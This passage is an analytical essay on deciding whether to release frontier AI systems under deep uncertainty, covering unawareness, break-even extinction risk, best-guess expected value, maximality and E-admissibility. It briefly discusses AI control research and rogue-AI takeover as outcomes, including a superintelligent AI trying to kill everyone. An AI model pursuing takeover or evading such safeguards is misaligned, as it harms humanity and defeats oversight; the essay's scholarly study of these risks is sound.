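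In the simplest version, catastrophes of a given kind occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes an average loss of ξ. The expected loss over t years is then λ × ξ × t. For example, if underwriters estimated that a scenario would occur once in a thousand years on average and cost $200 billion, it would add $200 million a year to the expected loss.

For every category of risk, the method needs scenarios that specify who does what, in which order, and where a different decision would have prevented the loss. It also needs a rate and a cost for each scenario, from people with experience in estimating both. Underwriters are well placed to estimate costs, since they know what buildings and hospital treatment cost. But they have no claims history from which to estimate the rate, λ, and the Atlanta exercise covers only losses. The rate would therefore still be a judgment, although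 about a much more specific event than "an AI catastrophe". Writing scenarios could also show that some frightening stories depend on a long chain of unlikely steps. However, the method covers only harms, so even if it worked perfectly, it could not show whether a release's net effect is good or bad. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot remove deep ambiguity.

### The argument from unawareness

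Benefits can be as hard to foresee as harms. DiGiovanni uses the word *unawareness* for not having thought of some of the possible outcomes, or having only a coarse description of them, and has built a general argument on it. The argument concerns people who want to choose whatever has the best consequences overall, counting everyone impartially and however far in the future. It has three premises:

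1. Such a person is justified in preferring one action to another only if they have grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, aware of all the possibilities, would give it the higher expected value.
2. Someone whose understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough has no such grounds. They can't expect the idealised verdict to favour either action, or to be a tie.
3. Because of unawareness, people's understanding of any pair of actions is in fact that coarse.

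It follows that nobody is ever justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences, though they could still choose for other reasons.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. DiGiovanni's case for it starts with the "catch-all", every possibility that nobody has thought of. The possibilities people do think of are a biased sample, since they depend on what interests people, what they read and whom they talk to. The sample could make an action look better or worse than it is, and nobody knows which. Familiar possibilities are also coarse. For example, "Misaligned AI takes over" describes a vast number of futures, some much worse than others.

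DiGiovanni illustrates this with a model of work on *AI control*, a branch of safety research that looks for safeguards that hold even if an AI system has bad goals. The model has four long-run outcomes: a future shaped by rogue AI, one shaped by benevolent humans, one shaped by malevolent humans, and everything else, including catastrophes that stop humanity from ever settling space. The research shifts the chance of each outcome, and its net effect is the sum of each shift multiplied by the value of the outcome:

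Net effect = sum over the four outcomes of (change in probability) × (value)

The four shifts must add up to zero, because any probability that one outcome loses has to go to the others. In one pair of calculations, only the value of the benevolent future changes:

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution if benevolent future is worth 2.0 | Contribution if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
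| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect | 0 | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both columns, the research works as its supporters hope and makes rogue AI two percentage points less likely, but in the second column its net effect is still harmful.

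A value of 0.2 makes a future under benevolent humans much worse than one under rogue AI. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might turn out to be more stubborn about philosophy, or worse at cooperating, than the AI systems that replaced them. The net effect is negative even with less extreme values, as long as the benevolent future is worth less than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue one. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, and most of the rest goes to "other", which has a value of zero here.

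Another pair of calculations keeps the values fixed but changes the research's effect on the chance of rogue AI. If the research raises that chance by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by the same amount, and the probability of "other" changes to offset the difference, the net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

DiGiovanni calls the inputs wild guesses. The calculations show that the sign can flip within ranges DiGiovanni finds reasonable, so the result may not hold for someone with good grounds for narrower ranges. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, have written that no reasonable set of probabilities makes efforts to reduce AI risk almost worthless. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such efforts might backfire.

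The same sum applies to building a frontier system or pausing work on one, since either would shift the chances of the four outcomes. The shifts might be much larger than those from one research programme, but multiplying them all by 100 would multiply the net effect by 100 without changing its sign. The sign depends on the shifts' proportions, which DiGiovanni's table doesn't estimate for building or pausing. The model also leaves out everything that happens before the long-run outcomes, including the cures and cyberattacks that a developer would expect from a release in the next few years. It gives a reason to doubt that an action is good overall just because it makes AI takeover less likely, and an equally good reason to doubt that an action is bad overall just because it makes takeover more likely. It does not show that the sign of any particular release's net effect is ambiguous.

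### Two replies

In an entry to a 2026 essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, Michael Dickens objects that the argument proves too much. Nobody can list every consequence of eating a sandwich either, and some unimagined mechanism might make a particular one deadly, yet people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni had anticipated the example, and argued that people understand roughly how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely. Dickens replies that this understanding by definition leaves out unknown mechanisms, and that nobody has eaten that particular sandwich before.

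Dickens is right that both of DiGiovanni's grounds come in degrees. But this offers little reassurance to frontier AI developers, who only partly understand how their system works inside and have only a few years' track record with other systems.

Dickens also argues that forecasting is a continuum, with dice rolls at one end, elections and wars in the middle, and the far future at the other end. Forecasters do well in the middle even though they can't list every possibility there, so Dickens sees no reason to draw a line beyond which forecasts become worthless. DiGiovanni doubts that this record carries over, partly because an action's effects on a civilisation with superintelligent AI may involve mechanisms unlike any that forecasters have dealt with. Dickens's argument is a fair objection to claims of a sharp line, but forecasters' skill could fade gradually and become too weak to show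 whether an action's net effect is good or bad long before it reached zero.

Finally, Dickens thinks that the unknowns cancel out in expectation. Suppose Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks which is heavier. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. Dickens would treat the piles as equal in expectation. If Alice then showed him a pebble from the left pile, he would lean slightly towards that pile, because an object picked at random is more likely to come from the heavier one. One commenter objected that the pebble is much better evidence than the earlier reasons, so it would make the left pile the better guess whether or not those reasons cancelled out. A fairer test would be a trivial new fact, such as a light wind blowing dust from one pile to the other.

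The piles resemble what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, but DiGiovanni's claim is about complex cluelessness, where there are substantial reasons on both sides and they don't clearly balance. Dickens can't imagine being in that position, and holds that if the evidence supports neither side, the two must be equally plausible. DiGiovanni replied that Dickens had missed the intuition behind the AI pause example, which is that any definite answer would be arbitrary. Neither has an argument that should persuade someone who doesn't already share their intuition.

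*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry, accepts most of DiGiovanni's reasoning and asks where it starts to apply. In the story, each stop on a train's route is a choice. The first, whether to press a button certain to wipe out humanity, is one almost anyone could make. Each later choice is a little more realistic: stopping a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone, stopping bioengineers with the same aim, preventing an American nuclear strike on Russia, and eventually persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. At each stop, the good deed has more ways to backfire. Preventing an attack that humanity would have survived might leave it less prepared for the next one, just as putting out every small forest fire can make a later fire worse. Passengers are supposed to get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but they disagree about where that happens.

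The story challenges the third premise, which covers any pair of actions. If the comparison holds at the first stop, DiGiovanni needs a reason to think it fails before the first choice that somebody actually faces. DiGiovanni has conceded that with much more evidence and better models "we'd be non-clueless about the comparisons of some actions", which allows the comparison to hold at the early stops but doesn't settle whether it holds at the later ones. A reader raised a different problem, that the button is an easy case only because its description already includes its long-run consequences. If the button were only labelled "guaranteed catastrophe", someone would still have to work out what pressing it would do.

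A developer could order its choices about a release in a similar way, from clearest to least clear. One of the clearest would be whether to add a reliable block to a system that would otherwise give anyone working instructions for a pandemic pathogen. In theory, the block could backfire. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe on the largest scale, so preventing a small disaster might delay those rules. Few people would leave the block off for that reason. Whether to release the system fully or hold it back is much less clear, and a developer who is sure about the block may still have no justified view on that choice.

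## Expected value with a single best guess

A developer who follows this rule settles on one figure for p, the chance that the system is harmful, and chooses the option with the highest expected value at that figure. In the release example, the best option depends on p as follows:

| Best guess for p | Option with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.071 | Full release |
| From about 0.071 to about 0.267 | Limited release |
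| Above about 0.267 | Hold back |

Full and limited release are equally good at 7.1%, and limited release breaks even at 26.7%, so holding back is not the best option at any figure between the two teams' estimates of 2% and 20%.

A small change in the guess can reverse the advice. At 7%, full release has an expected value of 3.00 and limited release 2.95, but at 7.2% the figures are 2.80 and 2.92. The method used to average the two teams' estimates can also reverse the advice. Their ordinary average of 11% favours limited release, but their geometric mean (the square root of 0.02 × 0.20) is about 6.3%, which favours full release.

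This sensitivity does little harm near 0.071, where the two releases are almost equally good. A developer whose guess is off by a fraction of a percentage point there loses almost nothing. A large error can lose much more. Suppose the developer guesses 6% and releases fully, when better evidence would have supported 20%. At 20%, full release has an expected value of −10, while limited release has +1. The opposite mistake loses less. A developer who guesses 8% when better evidence would have supported 2% gets +3.7 from limited release instead of +8 from full release.

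### The case for the rule

Under this rule, any two options can be compared. Once p is fixed, each option has a single expected value, so either one option's value is higher or the two are tied.

It also makes a developer's choices consistent over time. The expected value of a plan is a sum over all the ways events might unfold, so the best plan contains the best choice for each of them. A developer who updates p correctly as evidence arrives will still want to make that choice when the time comes. Such a developer also will not turn down both of Elga's bets, which together guarantee a profit. At any single probability, the expected values of the two bets add up to that profit, so at least one of them must be positive. But a developer who starts with an unfounded guess of 1% can follow the rule perfectly and still do great harm.

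Finally, the rule makes disagreements explicit. If two colleagues accept the payoffs in the release example but one wants a full release and the other a limited one, they must disagree about whether p is above or below 0.071. If they instead agree about p, they must disagree about the payoffs.

### Three calculations for advanced AI

Several researchers have used expected value to ask whether anyone should develop advanced AI. The harm in their models is human extinction, and they mostly calculate a break-even probability, the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

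Two of the three calculations below depend heavily on the *curvature* of utility. Utility measures how good people's lives are, and curvature measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. At a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. At any curvature above 1, utility has a ceiling, no matter how much people consume.

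The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

with the value of a year of life expressed in years of consumption. In the United States that value is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Starting the AI at all is therefore worthwhile only if the annual risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

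As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth, so at some point they should stop risking extinction for it. If the annual risk is 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With log utility, that happens only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold, so the best choice involves about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the value of life rises much faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, whatever the curvature.

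Jones calls these annual risks "completely made up" and offers no verdict on whether to stop AI. A second model doesn't use them and instead treats extinction as a one-off risk when AI is adopted, then solves for the break-even risk. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and people live for 100 years on average. At a curvature of 2, the break-even risk is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if AI also halves death rates, which doubles the average lifespan to 200 years. Longer lives make such a difference because their value has no ceiling in the model, unlike that of extra consumption.

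*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent social planner would accept in return for faster growth. It assumes that explosive growth requires people to hand over the main economic decisions to AI, because human decision-makers would slow it down. The planner can either keep growth at 1.75% a year or hand over those decisions, which brings much faster growth but a chance of immediate extinction. In the paper's preferred case, where AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and the utility function has a curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after the handover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough.

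The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different result by counting only people who are already alive. Since they will all die anyway, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

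(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, launching at once is better, because the deaths during the wait would outweigh the added safety. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

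### Inputs that flip the sign

The table shows how the break-even risk changes when one input changes. The 16%, 44% and 72% figures come from putting the stated inputs into the papers' formulas.

| Calculation | Change | Break-even risk before | Break-even risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Curvature of 2 instead of 1.01 | 35% | 4.9% |
| Jones | AI also halves death rates (curvature 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
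| Growiec and Prettner | Curvature of 1.5 instead of 1 | 45% | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | A year of life worth 6 years of consumption instead of about 430 (curvature 1.5) | 0.28% | 16% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy with AI of 60 years instead of 1,400 | 97% | 33% |
| Bostrom | Future years discounted by 3% a year | 97% | 44% |
| Bostrom | Life after AI also twice as good (3% discounting) | 44% | 72% |

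Suppose someone's best guess at the risk of extinction is 5%. This was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though that answer also covered permanent disempowerment. The changes in the first and third rows then turn the expected net effect from positive to negative, and those in the second and fourth rows turn it from negative to positive. At this guess, Bostrom's calculation favours launching in every row. At a guess of 50%, it favours launching if future years count in full, but never launching if the planner discounts them by 3%. If life afterwards is also twice as good, it favours launching despite the discount.

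The row about the value of life explains most of the gap between the two economic models. Growiec and Prettner measure utility from a subsistence level, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses 6 years, based on standard estimates of the value of life. Growiec and Prettner do have a reason to be more cautious than individuals, since a population can replace people who die but cannot recover from extinction. Jones also accepts that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although his model treats them alike. But that is a reason to add an explicit penalty for extinction, not to value life at 70 times the usual figure because of the choice of a subsistence level.

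Whether discounting the future less favours caution depends on the other inputs, even though it makes extinction a greater loss. In Jones's model, with a curvature of 2 and an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives benefit every future generation and, with birth rates fixed, make the population larger. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient planners tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. This is true of their results for log utility, but at a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

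Whether future people count therefore matters a great deal, but counting them doesn't always favour holding back. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by its reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a remote chance of immortality. With Bostrom's figures, the chance of success would have to exceed about 3%, so the reasoning wouldn't support every such gamble. But it would still support a 96% risk of ending humanity, which few people would want their ancestors to have taken. Bostrom does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but told another reader that it may be one part of a more plausible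 view.

These comparisons are possible because the models state their assumptions, which supports the claim that expected-value calculations make disagreements explicit. Such calculations also make mistakes easier to find. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses in AI development. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, which had searched for the best pause only among similar options, and the new results favoured a pause in some cases.

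### Can sensitivity analysis replace a credal set?

*Sensitivity analysis* means repeating a calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes. A defender of best guesses could say that this makes credal sets unnecessary, because a developer can choose one figure and then try others to see how much the answer depends on that choice.

In the release example, trying every p from 0.02 to 0.20 gives the same ranges of expected value as the credal set does. If one option had been best throughout, the developer could have chosen it without settling on a value of p. But the best option changes at p = 0.071, so under this rule the developer still has to use the original guess of 0.06. At that value, full release has an expected value of +4.0 and limited release +3.1, so the advice is still full release.

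Many developers would choose limited release at that point, because its expected value is positive across the whole range. This may be sensible, but they would no longer be following the rule, because they would be giving up 0.9 of expected value, on the best guess, for protection if that guess is badly wrong. They need another rule to decide how much expected value to give up for protection.

Jones's first model raises the same difficulty. With log utility, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years if the annual extinction risk is 1%, and not to run it at all if the risk is 2%. Jones thinks the range of uncertainty surely includes both figures. Someone who insists on a single answer can average over the two possibilities. If they are equally likely, the best choice is to run the AI for about seven and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 11%. If the 2% figure is twice as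 likely as the 1% figure, the best choice is not to start. Either average gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the weights, and the made-up figures give no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other.

Someone also has to choose which inputs to try. Leaving out an annual risk of 2% because it seems too high requires the same judgment as leaving it out of a credal set. But sensitivity analysis has two uses that a set of probabilities lacks. It can cover disagreements about values, such as whether future people count, as well as disagreements about probabilities. It can also show where more research would help. A study that could determine whether p is above or below 0.071 would be far more useful to the developer than one that could only distinguish 12% from 15%, since limited release is the best option at both of those values.

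### What a best guess hides

One objection is that a single number makes a decision look better supported than it is. Under this rule, a firm guess of 6% and a fragile one lead to the same decision. If the developer tells its board only that full release has an expected value of +4, neither the board nor the people who would bear the harm can tell which kind of guess the figure is based on.

Defenders of best guesses reply that people who refuse to name a number make the same judgment implicitly. Growiec and Prettner, for example, decline to predict *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes human extinction, because such an event has no precedent. They calculate the tolerable risk instead. But they also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, which requires some view of the actual risk.

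Their examples introduce that view. They match the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of extinction risk, less than 0.01%, to a scenario in which AI has only a 0.5% chance of taking over. They write that even at LeCun's estimate, a planner with log utility would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. But they calculate this for a world where AI has already taken over, when the chance of extinction in the same scenario is about 2%, or about 200 times LeCun's figure. A reader who thinks a takeover is unlikely has no reason to accept the conclusion, and an explicit best guess for the overall risk would have made that obvious.

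A supposedly neutral starting point can also imply a best guess. In a model where the planner learns from safety tests, Bostrom assigns equal probability to seven levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, and calls this "agnostic". These levels average exactly 50%, so the planner's initial best guess is ten times the survey median.

The reply shows that deciding about a release requires some judgment of the probabilities, but not that this judgment has to be a single number. Choosing limited release over holding back requires only the judgment that p is below 0.267, and both teams in the release example agree on that. Choosing between full and limited release requires judging whether p is above or below 0.071, and the evidence isn't sufficient to tell.

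Developers can partly answer the objection by publishing the range and the switching points alongside the guess. The board would then know that the 6% figure was fragile and that 8% would have changed the advice. But under this rule the developer would still have to release fully, even if the evidence supported 8% just as well.

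## Maximality: ruling out only what is worse on every probability

A developer whose evidence supports 8% as well as 6% does not have to choose between them. *Maximality* keeps the whole credal set and rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. With A for the menu of options and P for the credal set, maximality permits an option a unless

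there is some option b in A such that Eₚ(b) > Eₚ(a) for every p in P

The economist Amartya Sen drew the underlying distinction between best and maximal options. A best option is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal option is one that no alternative is better than. Sen illustrated this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal, and eating from either is better than starving.

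The statistician Peter Walley applied the idea to sets of probabilities. In his version, as Troffaes explains it, someone prefers b to a if they would pay something to have b instead of a, which means that the lower expected value of the difference, b − a, is above zero. Taking the difference first ensures that the comparison uses the same probability for both options. Suppose the developer finds a fix that makes the limited release better by 0.1 whether or not the system is harmful. The fixed version ranges from +1.1 to +3.8 and the unfixed one from +1.0 to +3.7. These ranges overlap, so someone who looked only at them could not rule out the unfixed version. Maximality rules it out because the fixed version is better by 0.1 on every probability.

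### How a third option changes the answer

In the release example, the credal set contains every p from 0.02 to 0.20, and three comparisons cover the whole menu.

| Comparison | Difference in expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release minus holding back | 10 − 100p | +8 | −10 | Neither rules out the other |
| Limited release minus holding back | 4 − 15p | +3.7 | +1.0 | Limited release rules out holding back |
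| Full release minus limited release | 6 − 85p | +4.3 | −11 | Neither rules out the other |

If the developer can only release fully or hold back, maximality permits both. If a limited release is also possible, maximality rules out holding back and permits the other two. Whether full release would do more good than harm is as unclear as before, but the developer now knows that holding back is a mistake.

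This could not happen if full release and holding back were equally good, because anything better than one would also be better than the other. Mogensen points out that maximality violates *expansion consistency*, a condition Sen studied. The condition requires that if two options are both permitted, adding more options either leaves both permitted or rules both out. The violation makes sense here because limited release is better than holding back on every probability, but worse than full release when p is low.

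The economist Truman Bewley's 1986 working paper *Knightian Decision Theory* combined the same way of comparing options with a preference for the status quo, so that people stay with the status quo unless a change is better on every probability. A developer who has not released anything would therefore choose the limited release, because it is better on every probability than holding back, and full release is not. The developer would then stay with the limited release, because full release is not better than that on every probability either.

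Bewley's rule leads to a different result for a developer who has already released the system fully. Neither withdrawing the system nor restricting it is better on every probability, because full release is still worth +8 at 2%, so the full release stays in place. Two developers with the same evidence and options could end up with different products simply because one of them released first, which would be hard to justify to the people exposed to the harm. The result also depends on what counts as the status quo. A company that has announced a launch date might treat launching as the status quo and cancelling as the change.

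### Options that are never best

Suppose the limited release is impossible, and the only halfway option is a poor compromise worth +3 if the system is harmless and −37 if it is harmful. Its expected value is 3 − 40p.

| Option | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.10 | At p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 − 100p | +8 | 0 | −10 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor compromise | 3 − 40p | +2.2 | −1 | −5 |
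| Lottery: 35% chance of full release, otherwise hold back | 3.5 − 35p | +2.8 | 0 | −3.5 |

Leaving the lottery aside for now, the compromise is better than holding back only when p is below 0.075, and better than full release only when p is above about 0.117, so it is never the best of the three. Maximality still permits it because neither of the other two is better at every probability. The compromise is better than holding back at 2% and better than full release at 20%.

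*E-admissibility*, a rule formulated by the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one probability in the credal set. It permits full release, which is best when p is below 0.10, and holding back, which is best when p is above 0.10, but it rules out the compromise. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* notes that maximality and E-admissibility differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Maximality rules out an option if a single alternative beats it on every probability, while E-admissibility rules out an option if, on each probability, some alternative beats it, even if that alternative differs from one probability to another.

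The lottery in the table has a higher expected value than the compromise at every p. A developer who drew lots, with a 35% chance of full release and a 65% chance of holding back, would get an expected value of 0.35 × (10 − 100p), or 3.5 − 35p, which is 0.5 + 5p more than the compromise. A lottery with any chance of full release between 27.5% and 50% would also beat the compromise throughout the range. If such a lottery is available, maximality rules out the compromise too.

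The two rules always agree when there are only two options. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) explains Walley's proof that they also agree on longer menus if the menu includes every lottery over its options, and the credal set includes its own boundary and every average of its members. The range from 0.02 to 0.20, with both ends included, meets the conditions on the credal set. Schervish and colleagues found that the rules can disagree when part of the boundary is missing. In their example, an option that is never best survives comparison with every lottery.

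Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, gives an example in which maximality looks much worse. Someone is considering a claim so obscure that its reasonable probabilities run from below 1% to above 99%. They can choose an action that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, one that saves 100 lives if it is false, or one that saves one life for certain. Neither of the first two actions is better than the third on every probability, so maximality permits saving one life. But the person could toss a fair coin to choose between the first two, which would save 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of the claim.

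The philosopher Jesse Clifton doubts that someone who prefers neither possible result of a lottery to some option must prefer the lottery to that option. A developer who drew lots would end up with either full release or holding back, and wouldn't prefer that result to the compromise. Thornley replies that nobody has to choose a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of its parts, so it can never be better than all of them. Thornley advises choosing an option that is better than every other on at least one probability. On the menu with the poor compromise, that means either full release or holding back. This avoids Clifton's problem in practice, but the reason for rejecting the compromise is still a preference for the lottery.

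Mogensen prefers maximality to E-admissibility on balance, partly because it permits the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn. Another reason is that E-admissibility cannot be reduced to comparisons between two options at a time. It permits the compromise when the only alternative is full release, and when the only alternative is holding back, but not when both are available. A developer who uses maximality can always name a single alternative that rules an option out, and can tell both teams of assessors that this alternative would be better whichever team is right. A developer who rejects the compromise because of E-admissibility may have no such alternative to name, unless the board is willing to draw lots.

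### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* uses maximality to question a comparison that many people find obvious. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013 Miles Scott, who had finished treatment for leukaemia, spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco, at a cost to the city of about $105,000, which two donors covered. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bednets. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Donors who want to do as much good as possible would seem to have to choose the bednets, but Mogensen argues as follows:

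1. On any reasonable probabilities, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so poor that a donor's credal set should include at least one probability assignment on which the Make-A-Wish donation is better.
3. Under maximality, the donor should prefer the bednets only if they are better on every assignment in the set.
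4. So the donor does not have to prefer the bednets.

The first premise depends on how much could be at stake in the future. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. If that is even roughly right, a tiny effect on extinction risk would matter far more than one child's life.

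To support the second premise, Mogensen adds to Greaves's doubts about population. A larger population may produce more inventions, but it may also do more damage to the environment, and either could change the risk of extinction. There is no accepted theory of how wide a credal set should be, so Mogensen admits that nobody can prove that the set has to include an assignment favouring Make-A-Wish. The premise rests largely on intuition. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

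The argument has the same form when the choice is between developing a more capable AI system and refraining. The system's long-run effects could be far larger than its effects over the next few years, and they are good overall on some reasonable probabilities and bad overall on others. If neither option is better on every reasonable probability, maximality permits both.

The second premise is easier to accept for AI than for bednets. The known effects of bednets are good, and the doubt comes entirely from indirect effects. With AI, the feared harms are direct effects of the technology, and eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise. But the conclusion gives developers no grounds for calling those who refrain mistaken, and it gives supporters of a pause no grounds for calling developers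 mistaken.

It could also overturn the one firm result in the release example. Maximality rules out holding back only because the lowest expected value of limited release is +1.0. If unpredictable long-run effects could add or subtract up to 5 at any p, the expected value of limited release would range from −4 to +8.7, and maximality would permit holding back again. A developer who claims that limited release is better than holding back therefore needs a reason to think that these effects are small or about the same for both options.

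E-admissibility might give a clearer answer in both cases. If bednets do harm by increasing the population, a charity that provides family planning might do more good than one that grants wishes. Suppose some such alternative is better than Make-A-Wish on every probability on which bednets do worse than Make-A-Wish. Then donating to Make-A-Wish is never best, and E-admissibility rules it out, though maximality may still permit it. Mogensen is unsure whether reliable alternatives of this kind exist. Similarly, campaigning for a pause might be better than quietly refraining on the probabilities on which AI development is most dangerous. If so, and if developing is better on all the others, quietly refraining is never best.

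### Does maximality permit too much?

Critics usually complain that maximality permits almost anything. Social science rarely shows that one policy is better than another on every reasonable probability, so a government could choose nearly any policy. The same applies to ordinary decisions such as choosing a degree course or having children.

The result is not absurd for ordinary decisions. Most people think it can be reasonable either to have children or not to, and that someone who chooses one doesn't have to prove that the other would have been worse. Maximality also doesn't treat the two options as equally good, so it doesn't imply that people should be indifferent between them.

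The complaint is stronger when an action seems plainly wrong. A wide enough credal set will include a probability on which even a reliable block on instructions for making a pandemic pathogen does more harm than good, so maximality would permit the developer to omit the block.

A defender of maximality could reply that the evidence gives good reason to exclude such a probability. That is sound, but if developers exclude far-fetched scenarios in which the block backfires, then by the same standard they can't rely on equally far-fetched scenarios to keep a release permissible. A defender could also reply that the developer has a duty to include the block whatever its remote effects, but that duty has to come from outside the rule.

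Maximality also becomes less permissive as evidence accumulates, because, as Troffaes notes, removing probabilities from the credal set can rule out more options but never restore any. If the developer could exclude every p above 0.07, full release would beat limited release at every remaining p and would be the only permitted option. If the developer could instead exclude every p below 0.08, only limited release would be permitted. Maximality permits both in the release example because the evidence is compatible with both 2% and 20%, and a rule that selected one option there would have to rely on something other than the evidence about p.

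Thornley thinks that ruling out options that are never best would narrow the choice considerably. It is hard to see how reflection could lead anyone to think that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than giving both $4.99 and $5.01. The same could apply to releasing a system to exactly 10,000 users. After a reader objected, Thornley conceded that this test is not enough, because the $5 donation might tie with its neighbours and so still be among the best options. Clifton also doubts that people can tell which real strategies are never best, since strategies can vary in so many ways at once.

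### One probability's veto, and degrees of justification

Lewis's complaint that a single probability can block a comparison applies to maximality. Suppose a third team of assessors puts p at 27%, and the developer extends the credal set to include it. Limited release then has an expected value of −0.05 at the top of the range and +3.7 at the bottom. The expected loss of 0.05 at the top is enough to make holding back permissible again.

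One reply is that the probabilities in a credal set should not be counted like votes. Calling 27% an outlier implies that it has less support than the others, which may be a reason to leave it out if the developer can defend that judgment. This reply works when the set has a clear boundary, but defenders of credal sets accept that the boundary is vague. It is odd for the verdict on holding back to change completely depending on whether the set stops at 26% or 27%.

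Magnus Vinding, another entrant in the 2026 competition on DiGiovanni's argument, proposed that justification should come in degrees. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe a formula from Vinding's essay, which shared second place behind Thornley's. It uses the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and half the width of that range:

Degree to which a is better than b = (midpoint of a − midpoint of b) ÷ (half-width of a + half-width of b)

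An option that is better on every probability scores 1. With the original credal set, limited release therefore scores 1 against holding back. When the set extends to 27%, the expected value of limited release has a midpoint of 1.825 and a half-width of 1.875. Both are zero for holding back, so the score is 1.825 ÷ 1.875, or about 0.97. The third team's estimate now makes only a small difference.

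The formula also compares the two options that maximality leaves open. With the original set, limited release has a midpoint of 2.35 and a half-width of 1.35, and full release has a midpoint of −1 and a half-width of 9. Limited release is therefore better than full release to a degree of 3.35 ÷ 10.35, or about 0.32. Holding back is better than full release to a degree of about 0.11.

Comparing the midpoints of these ranges favours the same options as a best guess of 11%, because expected value is linear in p and so each midpoint is the option's expected value at p = 0.11. The comparison therefore needs a similar defence of why the middle of the range should be given so much weight.

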